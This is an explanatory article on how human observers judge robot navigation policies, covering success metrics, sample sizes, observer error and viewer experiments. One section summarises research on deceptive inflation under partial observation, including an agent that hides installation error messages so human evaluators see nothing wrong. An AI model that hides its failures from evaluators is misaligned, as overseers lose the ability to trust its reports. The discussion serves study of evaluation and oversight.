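# Human observers as judges of robot navigation policies

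## What observers are asked to judge, and what counts as true performance

In human evaluation of robot navigation, people watch robots move and judge how well they did. Researchers use it mostly to compare control policies. A policy is the rule, now usually learned, that a robot uses to turn what it senses into movement. Two robots with identical bodies can run quite different policies.

Suppose a hotel is choosing between two delivery robots. A viewer watches videos of each robot crossing the lobby four times, from the front desk to the lifts, and then says which one the hotel should deploy. Robot A swings wide around the guests and reaches the lifts every time. Robot B drives between the guests and arrives sooner, except on one crossing, when it stops behind a luggage trolley and stays there. Most people would have an opinion after watching these clips, but whether it is correct depends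 on what "better" means, and researchers have settled less of that than one might expect.

### Runs, returns and the performance of a policy

Each crossing is a run: one attempt at the task from start to end, which papers also call an episode, a rollout or a trajectory. The hotel has little interest in these particular runs. It wants to know about all the crossings the robot will make over the next few years, including the ones with wet floors and school groups that happen not to be in the clips. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the formal version, for cars, though the definitions carry over. Let $\tau$ be a run and $G(\tau)$ a score for that run. The performance of the policy $\pi$ is then the expected score,

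$$J(\pi) = E[G(\tau)],$$

over the starting situations that the policy has to handle. Nobody can observe $J$ directly. People observe runs, and the mean of $G$ over a sample of runs is an unbiased estimate of $J$, as long as the sample comes from the right mix of situations. True performance is $J$ for some stated $G$. Observed performance is the score or rank that people give the policy after seeing a few runs.

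In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error on numerical rewards, the return $G$ is the sum of the rewards in one run. The designers write the reward function. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) uses a typical one for robots in crowds, with +1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, a mild penalty for coming within 0.2 m of a person, and zero otherwise. If we ignore the mild penalty and assume that a collision ends the run, a policy that reaches the goal in 80% of its runs and hits somebody in the other 20% has an average return of 0.75. A policy that never touches anyone but runs out of time in 30% of its runs averages 0.70. The first policy has the higher return, but a hotel manager would probably choose the second.

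Returns are also hard to compare between papers. *HiCrowd* (2026), another crowd-navigation method, adds a reward for following the flow of pedestrians, so its totals are on a different scale. *Reinforcement Learning based Voice Interaction to Clear Path for Robots* (2022), about robots entering lifts, nevertheless calls the average return a comprehensive evaluation, while granting that a high value only means agreement with what the reward function defines as good. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on learned driving and judged that the reward functions in 13 of them rewarded behaviour the designers thought would lead to good driving, as well as outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. An observer who disagrees with the return in such a case may be right.

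### Arrival, collisions and path length

Papers usually report simpler measures alongside the return or instead of it. The success rate is the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal, the collision rate is usually the share in which it hits something, and the timeout rate is the share in which it runs out of time.

Papers define collision rate differently. *CoCoNav* (2026) counts the runs with at least one collision. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023), a set of recommendations from a 2022 symposium, instead averages the number of collisions per run. If a robot makes ten runs and bumps into people five times during one of them, its collision rate is 10% by the first definition and 0.5 by the second. Definitions of navigation time also differ. *CoCoNav* averages it over all runs, whereas *Towards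 Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) averages it over successful runs only, so a policy can look fast because it fails on the difficult crossings.

The best-known combined measure is success weighted by path length, or SPL, which Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed as the primary yardstick for navigation. For $N$ runs,

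$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_N}{N},$$

where $q_i$ is the score of run $i$. A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores $L/P$, the length $L$ of the shortest possible route divided by the length $P$ of the route the robot took, with 1 as the maximum. In the lobby, let the shortest route be 20 m. Robot A succeeds on all four runs but travels 30 m each time, so every run scores 20/30 and its SPL is 0.67. Robot B travels 20 m on three runs and fails on the fourth, which gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. Robot A has the better success rate and Robot B the better SPL. A viewer who picks A has therefore agreed with one ground truth and contradicted another without misperceiving anything on the screen. Knox and colleagues make the general point that different performance metrics typically produce different rankings of the same policies.

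SPL doesn't penalize a robot for stopping or turning on the spot, because neither lengthens the path, as *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out. A person watching the same robot hesitate in front of the lifts would surely mark it down. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) adds that the all-or-nothing success term makes the average noisy, and that scores from sets of short routes and sets of long routes aren't comparable. Despite these criticisms, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still treats SPL as a key metric.

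Definitions of successful arrival vary. Anderson and colleagues count a run as successful only if the robot signals that it has finished while within a set distance of the goal. The default distance is twice the robot's body width, or 0.4 m for the simulated robots in their standard scenarios. In the 2026 survey, which covers robots that follow directions given in language, the usual threshold is 3 m. The survey also lists an "oracle" success rate, which counts any run in which the robot came close enough at some point, even if it then drove on. An observer who sees a robot pass the goal and keep going could therefore reasonably judge the run a success or a failure.

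In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them, all specialists, disagreed about whether a robot arm had succeeded when no one had written down what success meant. They watched the arm pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate for a few seconds while lowering the cup, and finally put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. The paper recommends defining success in detail beforehand, including whether the cup has to stay upright, and having one person write the criterion and another apply it.

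### Facts about the run, and the experience of the people in it

Arrival, collisions and elapsed time are facts about a run once they are defined. Each could in principle be measured, even if no one did, and an observer whose report contradicts these facts has made a mistake.

Comfort and courtesy belong to social navigation, in which a robot moves among people and is judged by its effect on them as well as by whether it arrives. Francis and colleagues list eight principles for it: safety, comfort, legibility (whether people can tell where the robot is heading), politeness, compliance with social norms, understanding of other agents, proactivity and fitness to the context. They consider the physical side of safety arguably measurable, since damage and collisions can be measured. They define comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress in the people around the robot, so what those people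 report is part of what is being measured. *Point of View* (2026), a study of how perspective affects ratings, similarly defines sociability by the norms that surrounding pedestrians expect the robot to follow. An outside observer can still be wrong about comfort, in the sense that their judgment differs from that of the people who were there.

An observer can make both sorts of error in a single run. Pirk, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, had a person and a robot meet at a blind corner, and the robot drove onto the person's foot. They note that an external observer would hardly notice this, but the participant did, and strongly agreed that the robot had nearly collided with them head-on. An observer could misjudge the physical event by scoring the run as free of contact, and the participant's experience by scoring it as pleasant.

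Many papers use distance as a proxy for comfort. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach* counts a "discomfort" case whenever the robot comes within 0.5 m of a person without touching them. This is easy to compute, but it is a guess about how the person feels. Francis and colleagues observe that acceptable distances shrink in a crowded space, and that politeness can matter less when a robot is rushing an emergency drug to a doctor. Efficiency measures can give a considerate robot a worse score, since it often takes a longer route or waits.

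Honour, Banisetty and Feil-Seifer, in *Perceived Social Intelligence*, tested whether onlookers rate a robot as more socially intelligent when it behaves considerately. The 69 participants with usable data each watched simple overhead animations of either a socially aware robot or a conventional one, and rated its social intelligence on 20 statements. The socially aware robot got clearly higher ratings when it went to the back of a queue, where the conventional one cut in at the front. It also did so when it joined a circle of people at the edge instead of pushing into the middle. In an art gallery scene the ratings did not differ significantly, perhaps because even the socially aware robot ended up closer to the picture than the human visitor was. Bystanders do notice gross rudeness, then, but the people in the queue were only outlines on a white background, so the ratings measure how the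 behaviour looks to an observer, which may differ from how it feels to someone in the queue.

People also differ in how they react to robots. Participants at the symposium told Francis and colleagues that users new to robots forgave fewer errors than robot researchers did, and that researchers forgave fewer than the "wranglers" who look after the machines every day. Several also described robots that had a good record around the development team but then collided with visitors, probably because the team had learned without noticing to keep out of the way. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that researchers who report comfort need to state whose comfort they mean, much as they need to state a distance threshold when they report a success rate.

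### Ratings, comparisons and rankings

The simplest form of judgement is a rating of one run or one policy. Pirk and colleagues asked each participant straight after a run to rate their agreement with four or five statements, such as "The robot got in my way", on a five-level scale. When a standard controller and a version trained on expert demonstrations each made 20 runs towards an oncoming person, their average ratings were 2.2 and 4.3 respectively, so such a scale can separate policies that differ a lot. Three participants who rated the same scenario gave similar averages of 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8, but three people are too few to show much about raters in general. *Human-centered Benchmarking for Socially-compliant Robot Navigation* (2022) combines 12 items from an established questionnaire with a single question about whether the person accepts the robot's behaviour, on the grounds that a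 single question suits large surveys.

In a pairwise comparison, an evaluator judges which of two policies did better. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a system for testing robot policies in simulation, shows the evaluator two videos with the same starting conditions and instruction, under double-blind conditions. The evaluator picks one or declares a tie, then writes down a reason, which the developers found made the judgements more accurate. Pairwise comparison avoids the problem that one person's 3 on a rating scale is another person's 4. However, it doesn't measure how good either policy was, so the preferred policy may still be unfit to deploy.

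A full ranking puts three or more policies in order. In *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023) asked video viewers to compare three crowd-navigation policies in pairs and to rank all three. The policies were snapshots of one learner at different stages of training, with mean returns of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5, which gave a known order to check the answers against. A random guess is right half the time for a pair and one time in six for a ranking of three, so the two accuracy figures from such a study shouldn't be compared directly.

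The judgement also depends on who gives it. A participant shares the space with the robot, a bystander watches live without taking part, and a video viewer sees only what the camera recorded. An expert may notice a localisation fault that the others miss, but may forgive a near miss that would alarm a guest. People who are present also differ in their interests. Francis and colleagues suggest that a passer-by cares mainly about discomfort, while someone receiving an object from the robot would want to know more about its movements.

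### Why there may be nothing better to consult

Asking viewers about collisions is a roundabout way to get the number if a collision counter exists, but often none does. Computing how close a robot came to each person requires everyone's position, which comes from a simulator, motion capture, or detection and tracking software that introduces its own errors. A hotel, for example, may have only a lobby camera, which records video but not positions.

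Rare failures are a separate obstacle. If both robots hit a guest about once in 500 crossings, a test of four crossings each will almost certainly record no collisions. Francis and colleagues note that very large field studies can capture rare events, but that such studies are the most expensive and potentially the most dangerous to run. With no collisions to count, people use hesitations and close passes as hints.

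Researchers have not agreed on which metrics to use for social behaviour. Francis and colleagues cite reviews that found close to a hundred in use, and they saw no convincing way to show that one is strictly better than another. Things don't seem to have improved much since. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of learned approaches, describes evaluation as unstandardized and fragmented. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) reports that new metrics keep appearing without evidence that they match what people perceive. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) found that current metrics capture only some of what people perceive.

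Some studies use human judgement as the standard instead of testing it. *Position* (2026), which evaluates models that score robot behaviour automatically, had no exact reward values for its real-robot runs, so it treats people's pairwise comparisons as the ground truth. Similarly, one of Knox and colleagues' checks on reward functions is whether they rank one run above another when people agree that it is better. This seems reasonable for behaviour that everyone can see and has a stake in. It's riskier for facts that viewers can miss, because a mistake shared by all the graders becomes part of the standard, which then can't reveal it.

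Francis and colleagues recommend that researchers report the standard navigation metrics and any thresholds, giving distributions as well as averages. They would use simulation to weed out bad policies, then validated surveys to assess social behavior once the robot is reliable enough to put near people. Some at the symposium considered surveys the gold standard, but others objected that they are costly, hard to get right, and unsuitable for deliberately weakened versions of a policy, which might not be safe around participants.

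The experts also disagree about how much each standard metric matters. In *How Do Robot Experts Measure the Success of Social Robot Navigation?*, Tsoi, Romero and Vázquez (2024) interviewed eight people, seven from industry and one from a university, and had them rank ten measures by importance, including completed goals, path length, path efficiency, time spent not moving, two degrees of coming too close to a person, and collisions. Their abstract describes avoiding collisions as the only universally important measure, though one of the eight did not rank it first.

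Beyond safety, the interviewees' answers to open questions varied. They mentioned the robot's ability to work out where it is, user privacy, communication through lights and speech, the number of tasks completed, the engineering time needed to recover from an error, and whether people enjoy having the robot around. Engineers and designers tended to talk about the robot's movements, and leaders about throughput and cost. Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of these views is. The interviewers also deliberately left the distances undefined, so two people who gave "distance violations" the same rank may have had different distances in mind.

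Tsoi and colleagues recommend ensuring safety first and then choosing the measures that matter most for the application. In the lobby, the viewer would first check that neither robot touched a guest, and would then have to ask the hotel whether a slow delivery or a stalled one is worse.

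## What watching a robot can and cannot reveal: sampling and hidden failures

Suppose the hotel defines the better policy as the one that fails less often, where a crossing fails if the robot doesn't reach the lifts or touches anything on the way. A viewer who accepts this definition can still pick the wrong robot, because the crossings in the clips may have gone unusually well or badly, and some failures may not show on the video. Watching more crossings makes an unrepresentative sample less likely, but it doesn't reveal failures that the camera never records. With those failures, more viewing may even do harm, since someone who has watched for hours will probably be more confident in the wrong answer.

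### What six runs can tell a perfect observer

Take an observer who never misses a failure. Robot A fails on 5% of its crossings and Robot B on 15%, and the observer watches six crossings of each. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

$$0.95^6 \times 0.85^6 \approx 0.28,$$

so in more than a quarter of such tests both robots look perfect. The same kind of arithmetic gives the other outcomes. A has fewer failures than B in 51% of tests, the two have equal numbers in 38% (mostly because neither failed), and B has fewer in the remaining 11%. An observer who tosses a coin after a tie would pick the better robot about 70% of the time. When people in an experiment choose correctly 70% of the time, then, they may have seen everything there was to see. Real viewers could do somewhat better if hesitations and close passes are reliable hints.

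A reliable verdict takes far more runs. By convention, a test should declare a difference between two equally good policies at most 5% of the time (the significance level), and should detect a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time (the power). For failure rates $a$ and $b$, the number of runs needed of each policy is then roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[a(1-a) + b(1-b)]}{(a-b)^2},$$

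where 7.85 comes from the two conventions. With rates of 5% and 15% this gives 137, and a slightly more careful version of the formula gives 140. If a crossing takes two minutes, the observer has over nine hours of video to watch.

The number of runs needed grows as policies improve. If engineers cut both failure rates to a tenth, A fails on 0.5% of crossings and B on 1.5%. B is still three times as likely to fail, but the numerator of the fraction has shrunk about tenfold and the denominator a hundredfold, so the observer now needs about 1,550 runs of each. Six runs of each would show no failure 89% of the time. The observer needs more runs because the gap is smaller, not because high success rates are harder to compare in themselves. A ten-point gap is hardest to detect in the middle of the scale, where *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, estimates that telling 60% from 70%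 takes about 356 runs per policy. But two policies that both succeed more than 98% of the time differ by less than two points, and a gap that small takes many runs to detect.

A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the 95% interval for the true success rate has a lower bound of 83.2%, according to *Physical AI*. The same calculation for six successes in six runs gives a lower bound of 54%. If a robot hits a guest on average once in 500 crossings, someone would have to watch about 1,500 crossings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

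### How many runs comparisons of real robots need

Most research on this question concerns robot arms, but the arithmetic also applies to navigation because it depends only on how often each policy succeeds. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) reports that evaluations of learned policies commonly use between 10 and 60 trials per setting. In its experiments, two well-known policies, Octo and OpenVLA, each made 100 attempts to put a carrot on a plate in a toy kitchen. Octo succeeded 68 times and OpenVLA 76 times. When the kitchen more often contained distracting objects, Octo succeeded 59 times. None of the paper's statistical tests could distinguish 68 from 76, or 59 from 68. The lead in success rate sometimes changed as the trials accumulated.

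If the true rates were the ones observed, even an idealised test given those rates in advance would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference after 200 trials of each policy, and would need about 500 to reach 80%. This is around ten times what researchers normally run. Viewers who watch a handful of clips of two such policies may therefore disagree about which is better even if they are equally skilled.

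Other recent work gives similar figures. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten episodes per task and reports that a success rate near 50% is then uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences smaller than ten points. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026), which compares two robots on tasks such as opening drawers, small subsets of the trials could reverse the apparent ranking. Precision improves with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the smallest detectable difference takes about four times as many. All these figures assume independent runs. Six clips from the same quiet morning in the lobby provide less information than six independent runs.

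Starting conditions can also mislead a viewer. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting positions, five times each. One policy succeeded in 72% of its runs and the other in 80%, and all the failures came from the same two positions. A viewer who saw the first policy only from the other three positions, and the second only from these two, would have seen the first succeed every time and the second half the time. After someone reorganised the lab, the first policy failed all eight runs from four of the five positions, where it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20.

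The usual way to keep an unusually hard start from counting against only one policy is to start both from matched conditions and compare them pair by pair. The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two policies get different results and on the size of the performance gap between them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, gives 57 matched pairs for a 20-point gap, which is fewer runs than two independent samples would need. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, gives 600 to 1,500 pairs for a 5-point gap and finds that 10 to 20 runs is the norm in the field.

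Even large studies leave many individual comparisons unresolved. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. Operators ran each policy 50 times per task on real arms, in random order and without knowing which policy was in control. The team also ran up to 200 simulated trials per task. Under ordinary conditions, the fine-tuned multitask policy and the single-task policy differed significantly on only four of the 16 simulated tasks that were part of the multitask policy's training. The multitask policy did better on three of those four, and it was significantly better when results from all 16 tasks were pooled. The team had aimed for tasks on which policies succeed about half the time, because policies can't be ranked on a task they can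 all do.

### Stopping early, and scoring more than success

Watching until one robot pulls ahead and then stopping can produce a false winner, because each new result is another chance for one robot to lead by luck. Observers are tempted to do this because they don't know the size of the gap beforehand. Snyder and colleagues simulated the practice by repeating an ordinary significance test as each result came in, and found false differences between equally good policies more often than the test's nominal 5%. A hotel manager who switches off the video as soon as Robot B stalls is doing the same thing informally.

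Experimenters can stop early without this problem if they use a test that allows for repeated looks. Snyder and colleagues' test, STEP, fixes a maximum number of trials and spreads the 5% risk of a false alarm across them, so each look requires stronger evidence than in an ordinary test. It stops quickly when the gap in success rates is wide. For two versions of a towel-folding policy with success rates of 56% and 92%, it reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum chosen, where the experimenters had run 50. When the gap is small, the test reaches its limit without making a decision. That seems right, but a viewer who has to pick a robot doesn't have that option.

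Evaluators can also get more out of each run. A policy that completes 90% of a task and then drops the object scores the same zero as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, replaced success and failure with a progress score between 0 and 1. Their test keeps a running total of evidence $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs, with scores $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$, it updates the total to

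$$X \leftarrow X\,[1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})],$$

where $\xi$ is a stake between 0 and 1, set before the results of that pair come in. If the new policy is no better than the old one, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The test therefore stops at 20 and declares the new policy better. With a full stake and scores of 0.8 and 0.4 every time, $X$ grows by a factor of 1.4 per pair and passes 20 after nine pairs.

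They applied this to the Toyota data. On one simulated fruit-sorting task, progress scores separated the policies after 18 runs of each, while success-or-failure scores took 77. On a real apple-cutting task, progress scores took 29 runs, and 50 runs scored as success or failure weren't enough. Across the five real tasks, progress scores saved about 45% of the planned runs, though neither kind of score led to a decision on one of them, installing a bicycle rotor. This may be part of why human judgement can be useful in small samples, because a person who notices how far the robot got, and how smoothly, is using more information than a tally of failures contains. But average progress and success rate can rank two policies differently, much as success rate and SPL did in the lobby, and partial progress may not matter to a hotel that needs its luggage delivered.

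The statistics above also depend on accurate scores, because they cannot correct a failure recorded as a success. In the Toyota study, people filled in the progress rubrics for the real arms by hand, and the team set up a separate check of their reliability. *PhAIL* combined an automatic detector with annotation, and the two disagreed on about 40% of episodes, which then needed manual review.

### Failures that look like successes

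An observer can make two kinds of mistake about a run with a definite outcome. Let $s$ be the probability that the observer recognises a success as a success, and $f$ the probability that the observer recognises a failure as a failure. If the true success rate is $p$, the observed success rate over many runs is

$$q = s\,p + (1-f)(1-p).$$

The first term counts real successes that the observer credits, and the second counts failures that pass for successes.

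In this example, both robots are worse than before, which keeps the numbers round, and they fail in different ways. Robot A succeeds on 80% of crossings, and when it fails it usually stops in the middle of the lobby, in plain view. Robot B succeeds on 70%. When it fails, it typically scrapes the wall beside the service door, just outside the camera's view, then drives back into the picture and on to the lifts. The observer recognises 95% of successes for either robot, but 90% of A's failures and only 40% of B's. Over 1,000 crossings of each, the observer would on average count 780 successes for A and 845 for B, although A actually succeeds 800 times and B 700.

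| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 800 | 700 |
| Successes the observer credits | 760 | 665 |
| Real failures | 200 | 300 |
| Failures the observer takes for successes | 20 | 180 |
| Observed successes | 780 | 845 |

The observed rates are 78% for A and 84.5% for B, so B appears better although it is the worse robot. Even a careful observer can make this error. With A's figures unchanged, the order flips once the observer catches fewer than about 62% of B's failures. More footage makes the wrong result more likely to be statistically significant. With about 565 crossings of each robot, a standard test would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference in B's favor.

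If the observer's error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the truth:

$$p = \frac{q - 1 + f}{s + f - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It correctly gives (0.78 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.80 for Robot A and (0.845 − 0.60)/0.35 = 0.70 for Robot B.

The correction works only if each robot gets its own value of $f$. Suppose a researcher checks the observer against a mixed set of clips from both robots and finds that the observer caught 60% of the failures overall, as the table implies (300 out of 500). With $f = 0.60$ for both, the formula gives 69% for A and 81% for B. The order is still wrong, and the gap has widened from 6.5 points to about 12. Any pooled value will leave the order wrong as long as $s + f$ exceeds 1, because the correction is then the same rising straight line for both robots, which can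 widen the gap between two observed scores but can't reverse their order. An overall figure such as "observers were 85% accurate" is therefore little help in judging whether they ranked the policies correctly. The ranking can be wrong if they missed a larger share of one policy's failures than of the other's, which depends on the camera, how each policy tends to fail, and the people watching.

Even with the right values of $s$ and $f$, the correction makes the estimate less precise. It divides by $s + f - 1$, which is 0.35 for Robot B, and this multiplies the sampling error in the reported success rate by almost three. After 100 crossings, the corrected success rate for B is uncertain by about 20 points either way, compared with 9 for a perfect observer, so it takes roughly five times as many crossings to reach the same precision. If $s + f$ equals 1, the observer is as likely to report a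 success after a failure as after a success, so the reports can't be used to estimate the success rate, however many crossings are observed.

Getting the right values is harder still. To estimate Robot B's $f$ to within ten points, a researcher would need about 90 real failures, which would take about 300 fully instrumented crossings. But those crossings would already give B's success rate to within about five points, so the researcher wouldn't need the observer. The correction makes more sense if the researcher can reuse the estimate for later tests of the same policy with the same camera, or can easily stage failures, though staged scrapes might be easier to spot than real ones.

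Observers can also mistake good crossings for failures, and this matters more as robots get better. If a policy fails on 1% of crossings and the observer wrongly marks 2% of good crossings as failures, then in 1,000 crossings the observer will record about 20 false failures and at most about 10 real ones.

When a sensor can detect the event, using one is usually simpler. Kress-Gazit and colleagues wanted an arm to push a bowl without touching the table. They used a contact sensor on the arm and the arm's height to compute whether each run broke this rule and by how much. The six policies they tested differed noticeably in how often they broke it. A bumper switch could similarly detect when Robot B touches the wall.

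### A judge who fills in what the camera missed

The formula uses fixed error rates for the observer, but people also draw conclusions about what they didn't see. For example, a viewer who watches a robot go behind a pillar and come out again will assume something about what happened in between.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical theory of human judges who see only part of what happens. The theory concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of runs and a learner trains a policy to produce runs they would prefer. In the main example, a software agent can hide the error messages from a failed installation, so the person comparing logs sees nothing wrong. The same definitions apply to a camera with a blind spot.

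Let $G(\tau)$ be the true score of a run $\tau$, as before. The judge sees only the footage, and forms a belief about which runs could have produced it. The observed score $G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)$ is the average true score under that belief. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which it looks better than it was, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\; G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)).$$

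Writing $J$ for a policy's average true score, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average observed score, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for the average errors, it follows that

$$\bar E^+ - \bar E^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J.$$

In a made-up example, a robot gets 10 points for reaching the lifts and loses 6 if it scrapes a wall. The shortest route has a narrow stretch that the camera doesn't cover. One policy drives through it slowly, losing 2 points for the extra time, and never touches the wall. Another drives through quickly and always scrapes it. A third takes a long detour in full view of the camera and loses 4 points. A trusting judge assumes a 10% chance of a scrape whenever the robot is out of sight, and a suspicious judge assumes 80%.

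| Policy | True score | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no scrape | 8 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Quick, always scrapes | 4 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Detour in full view | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The slow policy is the best, but neither judge picks it. The trusting judge prefers the policy that scrapes the wall, which has an overestimation error of 5.4. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that a policy has both a higher overestimation error and a higher observed score than a reference policy, here the slow one. The suspicious judge prefers the detour, which wastes time but gives the judge no reason for suspicion. They call this overjustification, meaning that a policy has both a lower underestimation error and a lower true score than the reference. Neither definition requires intent, so a driving policy that has never represented the camera can still meet the definition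 of deceptive inflation.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem concerns a policy that has the highest observed score but not the highest true score. Compared with a policy that has the highest true score but not the highest observed score, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that what happens completely determines the footage, and that the learner has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest observed score. It also assumes that the judge's beliefs don't depend on which policy is at work, and that the judge is more likely to prefer a run the larger its advantage in expected score. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't choose this way, but they consider this last assumption generous and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

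For someone who only wants to rank robots, a lemma in the paper's appendix is more useful than the theorem. It applies to any two policies that the judge puts in the wrong order, even if neither is the best available. If the worse policy has the higher observed score, the identity above implies that the judge must overestimate it more than the better one, or underestimate it less, or both. The lemma doesn't assume a learner or any theory of how people choose.

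If a success counts as 1, a failure as 0, and the observer's verdict is the observed score, the wall-scraping Robot B shows deceptive inflation relative to Robot A. Its average overestimation is 0.18 (the 180 missed failures in 1,000), against 0.02 for A. B also marginally meets the definition of overjustification, because its average underestimation is 0.035 against A's 0.04, but this is only because B has fewer successes for the observer to misjudge. The labels therefore classify errors correctly but don't always describe anything a robot does, and it would be a mistake to infer a motive or even a strategy from them.

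A judge can also overestimate a policy without ranking it wrongly. Lang and colleagues construct small cases in which the policy that looks best is better or worse than it seems, and in either case may or may not be truly the best. If viewers overrate every robot by ten points, the ranking stays the same. It can change only when the error differs between policies, as with the pooled value of $f$.

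The paper proves that the errors would be zero on average if the judge knew exactly how each policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, but calls this case unrealistic. A judge who already knew that the quick policy always scrapes the wall, for example, wouldn't need the video.

Lang and colleagues show that finding out what judges believe and correcting for it works only sometimes. Suppose that whenever the robot comes out of the blind stretch, the judge thinks a scrape and a clean pass equally likely. If the clean pass becomes worth one point more and the hidden scrape one point less, the average is unchanged, so the judge makes the same choices as before. No number of comparisons can then reveal how much the judge minds a hidden scrape. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. In some of their examples it is large enough to permit very bad policies,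 but in others it disappears, and then small mistakes about the judge's beliefs lead only to small mistakes in the inferred scores.

The paper tests the correction on four versions of its software examples. Ordinary learning found the best policy in none of them, while learning that accounted for the judge's limited view found it in three, though the paper attributes one of those successes to luck. The judges were simulated and their beliefs known exactly, so the results show that the idea can work but give little evidence of how well it would work with people. The paper also suggests a more practical approach of combining many easily collected judgements from a partial view with a few from a full view, which are harder to collect. For the hotel, that could mean having somebody walk behind each robot on some of its crossings and check the wall.

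## Experiments in which people choose the better of two policies

To test whether viewers pick the right policy, a researcher has to know beforehand which policy is better. Researchers usually run several versions of a learned policy many times each in a simulator and rank them by average score. Viewers then see a few clips, without the scores, and say which version is better. Only a handful of such experiments exist. One used a robot moving through a crowd, and the others used computer games and similar toy worlds.

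### Three versions of one crowd-navigation policy

Du and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the hotel's problem. Their simulated robot had to get through a crowd of ten pedestrians to a goal without touching anyone. They saved three versions of its policy, after 5.0, 7.4 and 12 million steps of training, and each version had a higher mean return than the one before. They recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them short clips of two versions heading for the same goal. After each clip, the viewer picked the better robot, gave a reason and rated how hard the choice had been. In a second part, each viewer watched three clips, one for each pair of versions, with new start and goal positions, and ranked the three robots.

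The researchers drew the simulator events at random for the ordinary clips, and for the others they ran a search for events that would make the two robots behave as differently as possible.

| | Pairs judged correctly | Rankings entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 65 of 120 (54%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Clips found by the search | 114 of 120 (95%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Random guessing | 50% | 17% |

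The 54% is hard to distinguish from guessing, though Du and colleagues describe it as moderate accuracy. If the 120 answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 45% to 63%. They probably weren't independent, because the counts imply that each of the 40 viewers gave three answers per type of clip, and someone who watches carefully for one pair is likely to watch carefully for the next. In the extreme case, where each person gets all three right or all three wrong, the 120 answers carry only as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval widens to 39% to 69%.

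The number of clips matters even more. Three pairs of policies and two sets of start and goal positions gave only six ordinary clips. If one of them happened to show the middle policy outperforming the best one, nearly everyone who saw it would have chosen wrongly, and recruiting more viewers wouldn't have helped. So the 54% is a fairly good estimate for these six clips, but a much weaker one for ordinary clips in general.

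The gap between 54% and 95% is too large for any of this to explain. If the same 40 people judged both kinds of clip, as the counts suggest, they could recognise the better robot when the footage made the difference plain, so their trouble with the ordinary clips must have come mostly from what the clips contained. In some of those clips the worse policy may have had the better run, and a viewer who judged the clip correctly would then have chosen the worse policy. The returns from the runs in the clips would show whether this happened, but Du and colleagues don't report them.

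If viewers judge each pair with 95% accuracy, about 90% of their rankings of three robots should be correct, excluding circular answers (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). Only 65% were. Viewers had to remember which numbered robot was which across three videos, and perhaps some lost track. For the ordinary clips, the same calculation predicts 21%, and the observed 30% is within the range of chance for 40 people. Someone choosing among three robots may therefore do better to compare them one pair at a time.

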